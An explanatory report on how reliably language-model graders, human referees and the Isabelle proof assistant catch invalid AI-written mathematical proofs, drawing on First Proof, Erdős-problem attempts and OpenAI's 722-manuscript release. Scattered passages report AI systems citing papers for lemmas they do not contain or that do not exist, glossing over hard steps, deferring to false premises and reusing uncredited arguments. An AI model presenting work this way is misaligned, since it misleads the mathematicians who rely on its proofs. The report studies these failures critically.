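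There is much less evidence on research proofs. *LemmaBench* (2026) asks models to prove research-level lemmas and uses other models to grade the proofs, but mathematicians reviewed only 44 of them. The model grader tended to reject proofs for imprecise wording that the mathematicians would have ignored. BrokenArXiv, the test of false research claims in *Beyond Benchmarks*, also uses a model grader, but that grader is told the claim is false, so it doesn't have to find the error. Neither benchmark reliably estimates how often a grader accepts an invalid research proof.

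### What a pass is worth

Even with an accurate grader, the chance that an accepted proof is valid depends on the share of submitted proofs that are valid. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 proofs and is right 90% of the time on both valid and invalid ones. If 43% are valid, as in the Open Proof Corpus, it passes 387 of the 430 valid proofs and 57 of the 570 invalid ones, so about 87% of the proofs it passes are valid.

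Now suppose only 5% are valid, as might happen with very hard problems. The same grader passes 45 of the 50 valid proofs and 95 of the 950 invalid ones, so only about 32% of the proofs it passes are valid. In general, if a share v of the proofs are valid, and the grader accepts a share a of the valid ones and a share b of the invalid ones, the share of accepted proofs that are valid is

va / (va + (1 − v)b).

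The grader's rejections are much more informative in the second case. It rejects 860 proofs, and only five of them are valid.

Real graders don't make the two kinds of mistake equally often. Grayzel also had GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B grade 1,000 proofs and combined their verdicts under two rules. Under the first, a proof passed if at least two models accepted it, and under the second, all three had to accept it. The next table shows the formula's results for both rules and for GPT-5.2 Pro on university proofs. The acceptance rates follow from the published results, except in the first row, which uses the 90% assumption.

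| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Passes that are valid, if 43% of proofs are | Passes that are valid, if 5% of proofs are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 87% | 32% |
| Two of three models accept | 91% | 16% | 81% | 23% |
| All three models accept | 78% | 7% | 90% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, university proofs | 91% | 38% | 64% | 11% |

On Grayzel's own proofs, about a third of which were valid, one in seven unanimous passes was wrong. Requiring all three models to agree makes a pass more reliable but also rejects more valid proofs. The last two columns assume that a grader's acceptance rates stay the same when the mix of proofs changes. Those rates could easily be worse on problems that the grader can't solve.

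### When graders miss the same errors

The three models in Grayzel's test accepted many of the same invalid proofs, so using all three as graders catches fewer errors than it would if they made mistakes independently. Separately, they accepted about 10%, 18% and 28% of the invalid proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted only about 0.5% of them. All three actually accepted about 7%, or 14 times as many, though some of these may be borderline proofs that the human graders only just failed.

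Judges also share mistakes outside mathematics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on tasks such as assessing answers to health questions. On 92 items that one judge got wrong, three language models repeated its mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if the mistakes had been independent.

A model is especially likely to miss errors in its own proofs, because whatever led it to write a false step may also make that step look correct. On the Open Proof Corpus, o3 judged 83.1% of all test proofs correctly but only 76.9% of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also did worst on their own proofs, though Qwen3-235B did not.

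This weakness can occur without favouritism. In the ProofGrader experiments, Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, but o3 gave its own 0.37 points too few, even though its grading errors were larger on its own proofs than on other models' proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for proofs by models from the same family after controlling for proof quality. Using a grader from another developer is still sensible, but it doesn't make the grader's errors independent.

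Running the same grader several times helps only with mistakes that vary from run to run. GPT-5's verdicts on the Open Proof Corpus were right 89.3% of the time, and taking the majority of five raised this to 90.8%. If its mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time, so GPT-5 must have made most of its mistakes repeatedly on the same proofs. Five matching verdicts from one model are therefore only slightly better evidence than one.

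Asking a grader to reconsider its own assessment also did little to improve accuracy. In one ProofGrader experiment, o3 graded a proof, criticized its assessment and then gave a final mark. Its mean error fell from 1.11 points to 1.06 after the criticism and was still 1.06 for the final mark.

A more adversarial method did better. MABGrader, from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, makes a model argue for every mark from 0 to 7 in turn. The same model then acts as a judge and repeatedly scores how fair one of the proposed marks is. To choose which mark to examine next, the program picks the one with the highest value of

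average score + c√(2 ln t / N),

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the judge has examined that mark, and c is a constant, set to 0.25 in the main experiments. The first term favours marks that the judge has found fair. The second favours marks it has rarely examined, so a plausible mark gets another chance after one bad score.

Compared with a single reading, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.33 to 0.57. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it did no better than a majority vote of 16 ordinary readings with the best prompt, at 0.66. Having to justify a low mark probably makes the model look for errors it would otherwise miss. But MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a mathematician with a new theorem won't have.

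### Choosing among several attempts

Graders can also pick the best of several proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose one. A proof chosen at random was valid 26% of the time. Choosing one that o4-mini had classed as correct, or the one it had marked highest, raised this to 36%. Ranking the proofs by comparing them in pairs raised it to 47%. The best version paired them as in a Swiss chess tournament, but a simpler knockout did almost as well with far fewer comparisons.

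Pairwise comparison can help even when the grader's marks are unreliable, because the grader only has to decide which of two proofs is better. But if all eight candidate proofs are invalid, the winner is invalid too. Even with the best method, more than half of the chosen proofs were wrong.

Detailed marks also helped in choosing among proofs. ProofGrader chose from 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems. Its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a pass-or-fail grader and 4.62 for the best available proofs. A pass-or-fail grader can't rank two proofs that it accepts, so it often picks the weaker one.

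Selection becomes risky when a system keeps writing proofs until the grader accepts one. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, so all its proofs are invalid, and the grader has an independent 10% chance of accepting each one. After 16 attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With the 7% rate of the unanimous vote, it is still about 68%. To account for this, a reader who sees only the accepted proof needs to know how many attempts the grader rejected first.

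## Errors found in proofs of research problems

Since late 2025, mathematicians have checked many model-written proofs of research problems. Most of these proofs came from the First Proof project, attempts at open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Only the second round of First Proof had experts grade every solution.

### The first round of First Proof

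On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians set the first ten questions, all from their own unpublished research. Each question had a proof of at most five pages. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the organisers posted the answers in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February, so anyone could try the problems for about a week without finding the solutions online. The test covered only the last stage of research, finding a proof once the question is clear.

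*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that expert review found an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct for about five of the ten problems. OpenAI ran the model on all ten, so about half of its attempts failed or remained in doubt. The paper also reports that a majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

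These totals are much better than those in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, which reported near-total failure on the same questions but probably describes weaker, publicly available models. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not part of the project, had expected such models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions.

The first round can't give a reliable error rate. Anyone could take part, nobody verified that a system had worked without human help, and mathematicians discussed the solutions informally online instead of grading them.

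### The second round

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe tests of four systems on ten new problems:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, from OpenAI, with a single prompt for each problem.
- ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which calls mostly GPT-5.5 Pro.
- The Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, which also calls GPT-5.5 Pro.
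- Momus, from Princeton, which calls Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ProofCouncil lost one solution to a technical fault, which left 39 to grade. At least two specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below "minor revisions" for poor writing or missing citations.

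Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories. The best solutions to two others needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry. One solution to a problem about a randomly driven differential equation particularly impressed the referees. It took a different approach from the human proof.

A problem counted as solved if any of the four systems solved it, so a reader with a single solution should expect a success rate below seven in ten. Problem 3, for example, counted as solved although the editors rejected two of its solutions. However, the problems were harder than a typical research question. The organisers had first tried them on several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 30-minute limit, and those models had solved none of the ten.

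### Detailed routine steps and missing hard ones

The referees repeatedly found solutions that worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that do not contain the result they were cited for. The amount of detail in a proof is therefore a poor guide to whether the difficult part has been proved.

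In Problem 3, for example, several coins each land heads with probability p, and the coins have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, for every choice of weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p.

Simple examples rule out many values of p. With two equal weights and p between 1/2 and 1, both coins must land heads, which has probability p², less than p. With three equal weights and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two coins must land heads. At p = 0.4, the probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is also less than p.

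The UCLA system handled these values correctly, along with p = 1/2 and p = 1. In the hard case, p up to 1/3, its proof relied on a false lemma, for which the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. The proof presented this lemma and a second one as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the works cited. All three referees recommended rejection.

ProofCouncil did better with a partial result. It proved the inequality when p is 1/k for any positive whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6. The referees judged the mathematics correct and the result for 2/k apparently new. The system missed a connection with a conjecture from the 1980s. The people who set the problem had used that connection to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but they had no complete answer either.

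Problem 2 tested whether a system would misapply a known theorem. Richard Schwartz, who set it, had published a proof in 2025 that a strip of paper can form a smooth Möbius band only if its length is more than √3 times its width. Problem 2 allows maps that stretch some edges of the strip and shrink others, which paper can't do, so the theorem does not apply.

Momus applied the theorem anyway, which amounted to assuming the result to be proved, though it labeled its solution as only partial. The other three systems adapted Schwartz's argument to the new setting, and all three solutions passed. Systems tended to do best on problems like this one, where a similar proof already existed.

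Momus also failed Problem 1, which asks whether a certain kind of structure exists. Such a structure exists, but Momus tried to prove that none does. Unlike the BrokenMath requests described earlier, which led to false proofs by assuming a false statement, this question was neutral, so deference to the user can't explain the error. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its results may understate what the model can do.

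The tests provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would admit failure on its own, because the prompt OpenAI supplied included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model could not report a gap without disobeying this instruction.

### Citations in research proofs

Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in 23 of the 39 solutions. In 12 of these, at least one citation was wrong, did not support the claim, or referred to something that does not exist. The academic teams' systems included citation checks, but many errors remained.

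Two of the three successful solutions to Problem 2 reused Schwartz's argument, down to the letters he uses as labels, without citing his paper. One of the referees, evidently Schwartz himself, called the omission "pretty shocking", but the proofs are still valid because they are self-contained. By contrast, when a solution cites a paper for a lemma that the paper does not contain, that step of the proof is unjustified, and the lemma may be false, as it was in the UCLA solution.

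Formal checking catches only some of these faults. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten research results by its Astra model, all with Lean proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that experts saw research misconduct in them, and described the model as far behind humans in academic rigour. A proof assistant would reject a step that relied on an unproved lemma, but it cannot check who first thought of an argument.

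### Attempts on the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed a very large number of problems across many sources. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which at the end of October 2025 listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open.

Earlier that month, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the work more accurately, reporting that the model located published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. The episode involved no invalid proof, because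 people had mistaken a successful literature search for new mathematics.

In January 2026, an AI system autonomously solved Erdős Problem 728 and wrote the proof in Lean. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognized as solved in this way with no earlier solution in the literature. However, the problem's statement on the website was vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. A vague problem can be easy under one reading and hard under another, so a valid proof does not always settle the version people cared about.

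In a much larger attempt, Google DeepMind researchers used Aletheia to screen 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, and human experts then evaluated the output. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the attempt addressed 13 problems. Five had seemingly new autonomous solutions, and the other eight turned out to have solutions in the literature already. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four autonomous solutions instead of five, perhaps because deciding whether a solution is both new and autonomous takes judgement.

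A conjecture counts as unsolved whether Aletheia gave up on it or wrote a convincing false proof, so a success rate of less than 2% (13 out of 700) does not mean that over 98% of its proofs were invalid.

A public wiki also records AI work on the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* contrasts this mixed record with First Proof, which gave every system the same fixed list of problems. The number of successes on the wiki can't be turned into a success rate, because people who try a problem and fail have little reason to add an entry.

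### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI is the only listed author. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

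The company described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to the company's repository. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalized results, which is also about 42% of 722. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes a much lower count from The Economist, which said that only 127 papers came with checking code. The two counts may use different units, since one Lean project could cover several manuscripts. By either count, most of the results had only an informal proof.

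OpenAI made the first withdrawals within a day of release because of a sign error in one manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. The error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI left notices on all three explaining the gap. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating one citation.

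A wrong sign is a simple algebra error, but in a set of linked manuscripts it can undermine whole papers. If one of the two dependent papers used the construction from the first manuscript without proving it again, a referee who received only that paper could have checked every line and still missed the error.

Accounts differ on who found the problem. OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both could be true if the audit and the outside experts found it at about the same time.

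It is also unclear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. They probably did not, because a formal version of the same argument would have failed at the wrong sign. But a Lean proof can follow a different route from the paper it accompanies, and it would then support the theorem without exposing the error in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the paper followed different routes in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

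Altogether, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, about 2.4%, within a day of the release. Some of the revisions only made the text clearer, so fewer than 17 of these manuscripts had invalid proofs. The number among all 722 could be much larger, because few people could have read more than a handful so soon. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge.

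Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November. It also reported that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions, but did not say how many. The corrections are public in the repository's change log.

### How mathematicians judged the release

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counted "dozens" of remarkable results, according to *« De la pure folie »* (2026). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that anyone who had proved the result about the zeta function would deserve an immediate Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He was commenting on the theorem's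 importance, and it was too early to judge the proof.

Other mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had released the work. Townsend thought it should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. This would have taken OpenAI little effort and let readers start with results whose proofs a program had already checked. Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

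The volume of proofs is a serious problem for anyone trying to verify them. First Proof recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 solutions, none longer than 12 pages. OpenAI's release would need 1,444 reports at two referees per manuscript, and many of the manuscripts run to more than 100 pages. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

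Peter Woit of Columbia University complained in *Slopocalypse* that the repository was so disorganized that he scrolled through a long list of papers before realizing it was only a fraction of the total. The Association for Human Mathematics, formed to oppose such releases, called the publication a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. An independent advisory group had recommended that companies disclose more about their methods, but OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts.

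Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University compared some of them to garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

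Ten years ago, it would have been sensible to reject a paper for clumsy writing. Klowden and Tao argue that such writing no longer signals weak mathematics, and the second round of First Proof supports this. The UCLA solution to Problem 1 was so pedantic that its referees struggled to follow it, and it proved facts that no mathematician would bother to prove, but the referees still found it correct. Editors who judge manuscripts by their readability will therefore reject some valid proofs and accept some invalid ones.

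Lee also could not settle the matter by asking another model. She showed at least one of the best-known results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it "a serious hallucination". Model graders without a reference solution make many mistakes even on olympiad proofs, so this verdict is weak evidence against the proof. But it suggests that a mathematician who relied on such a model could have trouble deciding which papers to read.

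Most of the objections would still apply if every theorem were true. A correct proof that nobody can read adds a theorem to the literature but explains very little, and other mathematicians can't easily reuse its methods. Sutherland's forecast of how many of the proofs are invalid seems the most reasonable so far, but nobody has refereed the collection.

On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem. Outsiders can't check the claim because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof may prevent a mistaken announcement from spreading, but OpenAI had already announced the result.

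### Failed attempts and unread proofs

For the October manuscripts, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The 372 families are about 9% of 4,000, but this isn't a success rate, since one family may answer several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct results that seemed minor. It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably posed them itself.

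Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. A list would show which kinds of problem the model can't solve. The failed attempts would be even more useful, because they would show whether the model reported failure or wrote an invalid proof. A mathematician who asks the model a new question sees its output without the selection that OpenAI applied before publishing. If the model usually writes an invalid proof when it fails, that mathematician will see a much higher share of invalid proofs than a reader of the repository does, even if nearly all the published proofs are correct.

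The published manuscripts that people check are not a random sample. A claim about the Riemann hypothesis attracts experts immediately, while an invalid proof of an obscure lemma may go unread for years. Readers also notice an obvious error, such as a wrong sign in a central formula, sooner than a missing case in a long argument. The number of errors found so far therefore depends as much on what readers check and notice as on the proofs themselves.

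A random sample would give a better estimate, though it would have to be fairly large. Suppose referees drew 30 manuscripts at random from the roughly 420 without a Lean proof, and found all 30 valid. If a share e of the manuscripts were invalid, the chance of drawing 30 valid ones would be about (1 − e)³⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 9.5%. The referees could then be fairly confident that at most about one in ten was invalid, which would still allow for about 40 undetected invalid proofs.

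## How Isabelle rejects a bad step

Referees and model graders judge a proof by reading it, but a proof assistant accepts a claim as a theorem only if it has a formal derivation. Isabelle, which dates from the 1980s, is among the oldest proof assistants still in wide use. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) mentions that Isabelle was used in verifying the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, and in proving an entire operating-system kernel correct.

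A much smaller theorem is enough to show how it works. For positive real numbers a and b,

a/b + b/a ≥ 2.

Suppose a language model offers this proof: "a/b + b/a = (a + b)²/(ab), which is at least 4, hence at least 2." The theorem is true, and (a + b)²/(ab) really is at least 4. But the equation is false. At a = b = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. Expanding the square shows that the right side is always too large by exactly 2:

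(a + b)²/(ab) = (a² + 2ab + b²)/(ab) = a/b + b/a + 2.

The model has in effect treated (a + b)² as a² + b², one of the algebra slips listed earlier. Its proof implies that a/b + b/a is at least 4, which is false. The proof then weakens this claim to say that the sum is at least 2, which is true. A reader who checks only the conclusion and the bound will find nothing wrong.

### Theorems that only the kernel can create

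Isabelle inherited its basic design from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. His previous system, at Stanford, kept running out of memory because it stored whole proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that the computer it ran on could address little more than 1 MB, shared among dozens of researchers. Milner decided that Edinburgh LCF would store only the theorems and discard the proof steps. He then needed a way to guarantee that every stored theorem had been proved.

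The guarantee came from the programming language ML. ML lets a programmer define an abstract type, a kind of data that the rest of the program can create only through a fixed set of functions. Edinburgh LCF has an abstract type called `thm`, for theorem. Its predefined values are axioms, and the functions that produce new values are the rules of inference. One of these functions takes the theorem "for all x, P(x)" and a term t, and returns the theorem P(t). If the first input does not have the form "for all x", the function raises an error and returns no theorem.

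Only the kernel, the code that defines the type `thm`, can produce a `thm`. In *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, Paulson (2012) reproduces the preface to the Edinburgh LCF manual, which states that "all values of type thm must be theorems". Isabelle's kernel is not tiny. In a mailing-list exchange with Ringer, Paulson pointed to one source file, `thm.ML`, but added that it relies on everything loaded before it, including a lot of library code for syntax and for running tasks in parallel.

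Tactics, the helper programs that fill in tedious steps, are outside the kernel. A tactic works backwards from a goal, returning subgoals that supposedly suffice to prove it and a function for turning theorems about the subgoals into a theorem about the goal. As Paulson and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that this function will produce the intended theorem. But it has to call the kernel's rules, so a faulty tactic can waste the user's time but cannot produce a false theorem.

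A language model is in the same position as a faulty tactic. It can write any text, but Isabelle accepts a theorem only if the kernel's rules can produce it. This check can still let an error through if the kernel has a fault or the formal statement is not the intended one.

### The bad proof as a series of claims

In the early systems, a proof was a program, a list of commands with few of the formulas they were meant to prove. Paulson and colleagues compare reading one to playing blindfold chess. Isabelle's Isar language, introduced in the late 1990s, has the writer state each intermediate claim. The model's proof looks like this in Isar:

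```
lemma
  fixes a b :: real
  assumes pos: "a > 0" "b > 0"
  shows "a/b + b/a ≥ 2"
proof -
  have identity: "a/b + b/a = (a + b)^2 / (a*b)"
    using pos by (simp add: field_simps power2_eq_square)
  have bound: "(a + b)^2 / (a*b) ≥ 4"
    sorry
  from identity bound show ?thesis
    by linarith
qed
```

The first four lines state the theorem. Each `have` states and names an intermediate claim, and `show ?thesis` returns to the theorem. Each `by` gives a proof method, which must prove the preceding claim. `simp` rewrites formulas using known equations, here including library rules for clearing denominators and expanding squares. `linarith` handles linear inequalities, treating expressions such as a/b as single unknowns. `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, because the model gave no reason for its claim that the expression is at least 4.

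This script and the later ones illustrate how the steps translate into Isabelle. They are not transcripts of an Isabelle session, and some steps might need a different method depending on the version of Isabelle.

Checking must stop at `identity`, whichever method the writer chooses. Multiplying both sides by ab gives a² + b² = a² + 2ab + b², so 2ab would have to be zero, which is impossible when a and b are positive. If Isabelle's logic is consistent and its kernel has no fault, it cannot derive this claim from the two assumptions.

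Isabelle can still check the other steps, because Isar's structure lets it check each part of a proof separately. The final step is valid, since x = y and y ≥ 4 imply x ≥ 2. The formal version therefore traces the failure to one equation, which is more useful than a verdict on the whole proof.

This works only if the script states the bad equation. If the script gives the theorem and a single proof method, with no intermediate claims, Isabelle accepts or rejects it without testing the equation.

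### Searching for a proof with Sledgehammer

When a proof method fails, the claim may still be true, and Isabelle has a tool for looking further. Sledgehammer passes the claim to outside programs that search for proofs automatically, such as E, Vampire and Z3. According to Blanchette (2025), in *Hammering Away*, the manual for the tool, it works as follows:

1. It picks out the facts most likely to be relevant, often hundreds of them, from the libraries that the user has loaded.
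2. It translates the claim and these facts into the simpler logics that the outside provers use, and runs several provers in parallel, with a default limit of 30 seconds.
3. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer notes which facts it used and tries to drop the unnecessary ones.
4. It then has Isabelle prove the claim again from that short list, usually with a method called `metis`, whose inferences all go through the kernel.

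Paulson (2022) explains in *Sledgehammer* that the tool's original version used the outside prover only to check that a proof existed and to identify the facts it needed. The weaker built-in prover could then find a proof because it had so few facts to consider. The outside prover's argument never reaches the kernel, so a bug in a prover such as Vampire could lead to a useless suggestion but not to a false theorem.

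Sledgehammer can't prove `identity`, because that claim is false. It might prove `bound`, which is true, but a failure to do so would be little evidence that `bound` is false. One of Sledgehammer's two filters for selecting facts scores each fact by the symbols it shares with the claim, giving more weight to unusual symbols. According to Blanchette, this filter does badly when all the symbols are common. That is the case for `bound`, an inequality made of plus signs, products and fractions. By default, Sledgehammer combines this filter with one based on machine learning, which may help. Many of the outside provers also lack procedures for arithmetic.

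Occasionally an outside prover finds a proof that `metis` cannot reproduce, either because the proof is too hard for it or for technical reasons. The user then has good reason to believe the claim but still has no theorem.

### Searching for a counterexample

Proof methods and Sledgehammer fail on a false claim, usually without showing that it is false. Paulson and colleagues say that novices and experts alike lose hours trying to prove false statements. Isabelle therefore includes tools that look for counterexamples.

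Quickcheck tests a claim on particular values, and Isabelle runs it automatically whenever someone types in a lemma. Suppose a user claims that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the original order. Quickcheck gives a counterexample made of two one-element lists. Joining and reversing them puts the second element first, but the claimed result leaves it second. Early versions tried random values, which works poorly when most of them violate the claim's assumption. Later versions also go through small values systematically and can build values that satisfy the assumption.

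Nitpick looks for a counterexample to a claim by limiting each type to a few values and running a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025), the tool's manual, includes the false claim that if i ≤ j and n ≤ m, then in + jm ≤ im + jn, which resembles the reversed inequalities that language models write. Nitpick finds the counterexample i = 0, j = 1, m = 1 and n = 0, for which the claim would give 1 ≤ 0.

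`identity` should be easy for either tool to refute, because every pair of positive numbers is a counterexample. Blanchette calls Nitpick's support for real numbers "rudimentary", but Nitpick does refute the claim that 4x + 3y is never 1/2, with x = 1/2 and y = −1/2. The finite set of reals it used included 1, 2 and 4, the values needed to evaluate both sides of `identity` at a = b = 1.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

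A claim in a formal proof can therefore be in one of three states. It is proved if the kernel has produced it as a theorem, refuted if someone has a genuine counterexample, and undecided otherwise. Here is how the model's argument stands before anyone repairs it:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a/b + b/a = (a + b)²/(ab) | Refuted | The sides are 2 and 4 at a = b = 1 |
| (a + b)²/(ab) ≥ 4 | Undecided | The model gave no proof |
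| The theorem follows from these two claims | Provable by `linarith` | It is a linear inequality |
| a/b + b/a ≥ 2 | Undecided | The only proof offered uses a false claim |

Both undecided claims are true. A program that reported every failed check as an error would not distinguish them from the false equation, and a model given that report might discard a true claim or keep trying to prove a false one.

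Blanchette lists five possible outcomes for a Nitpick run: a genuine counterexample, a "quasi genuine" one, a potential one, none, and unknown. Only a genuine counterexample clearly refutes a claim. A quasi-genuine one may conflict with an axiom Nitpick left out, or depend on an option the user should not have set. A potential one may be spurious, which often happens when a claim concerns infinitely many numbers and Nitpick has checked only some of them.

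A claim can be false even when Nitpick finds no counterexample. One claim in the manual is, in effect, that every property holds of the function that adds 1 to a number. This is false, but Nitpick finds no counterexample because on any finite set of numbers the function is undefined at the largest one. Another claim holds in worlds with one or two objects but fails in a world with three, where Nitpick finds a counterexample. After the user adds the missing assumption, Nitpick finds no counterexample in worlds of up to 50 objects, but this doesn't prove the repaired claim. Sledgehammer then finds a proof.

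Even a reported counterexample can be wrong, since Nitpick's answers do not go through the kernel. The manual describes a function defined only for positive whole numbers and a lemma about its value at zero. Nitpick reports a counterexample, and the next line of the script proves the lemma. Such cases depend on how Isabelle represents functions internally, and they are unlikely to trouble someone who is checking an inequality. Where it matters, the user can have the kernel confirm a counterexample by proving that the claim fails for those values:

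```
lemma "(1::real)/1 + 1/1 ≠ (1 + 1)^2 / (1*1)"
  by simp
```

### The repair, and theorems proved by another route

The theorem follows from the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. Since a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)², dividing by ab gives

a/b + b/a − 2 = (a − b)²/(ab).

The right side is a square divided by a positive number, so it is at least zero. In Isar, the statement of the lemma stays the same and the proof becomes:

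```
proof -
  have identity: "a/b + b/a - 2 = (a - b)^2 / (a*b)"
    using pos by (simp add: field_simps power2_eq_square)
  have bound: "(a - b)^2 / (a*b) ≥ 0"
    using pos by simp
  from identity bound show ?thesis
    by linarith
qed
```

Like the bad proof, this one consists of an identity, then a bound, then a comparison, but now all three steps are true. Subtracting 2 from the right side of the model's equation would have been a smaller fix. The equation would then be correct, and the bound of 4 would give exactly 4 − 2 = 2. That version would still need a proof of the bound, which also follows from (a − b)² ≥ 0, because (a + b)² − 4ab = (a − b)².

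The model's proof was therefore close to a correct one, which creates a problem for anyone who uses Isabelle to grade it. If the grader's software removes the failed steps and uses Sledgehammer to search for a proof of the theorem directly, the search could well succeed, because Isabelle's library already contains the fact that 2xy ≤ x² + y². The kernel would then correctly accept the theorem, but the false equation would not appear in the formal proof. A report that "Isabelle verified the result" would be accurate, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the model's argument was valid.

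Paulson explains that Isabelle's kernel checks only the low-level inferences, not the high-level proof. He concludes that the high-level script should be readable, with its intermediate claims written out, so that a sceptical mathematician can follow the argument without trusting the software. A readable script can also expose a wrong definition, because the proof will not go the way a mathematician expects.

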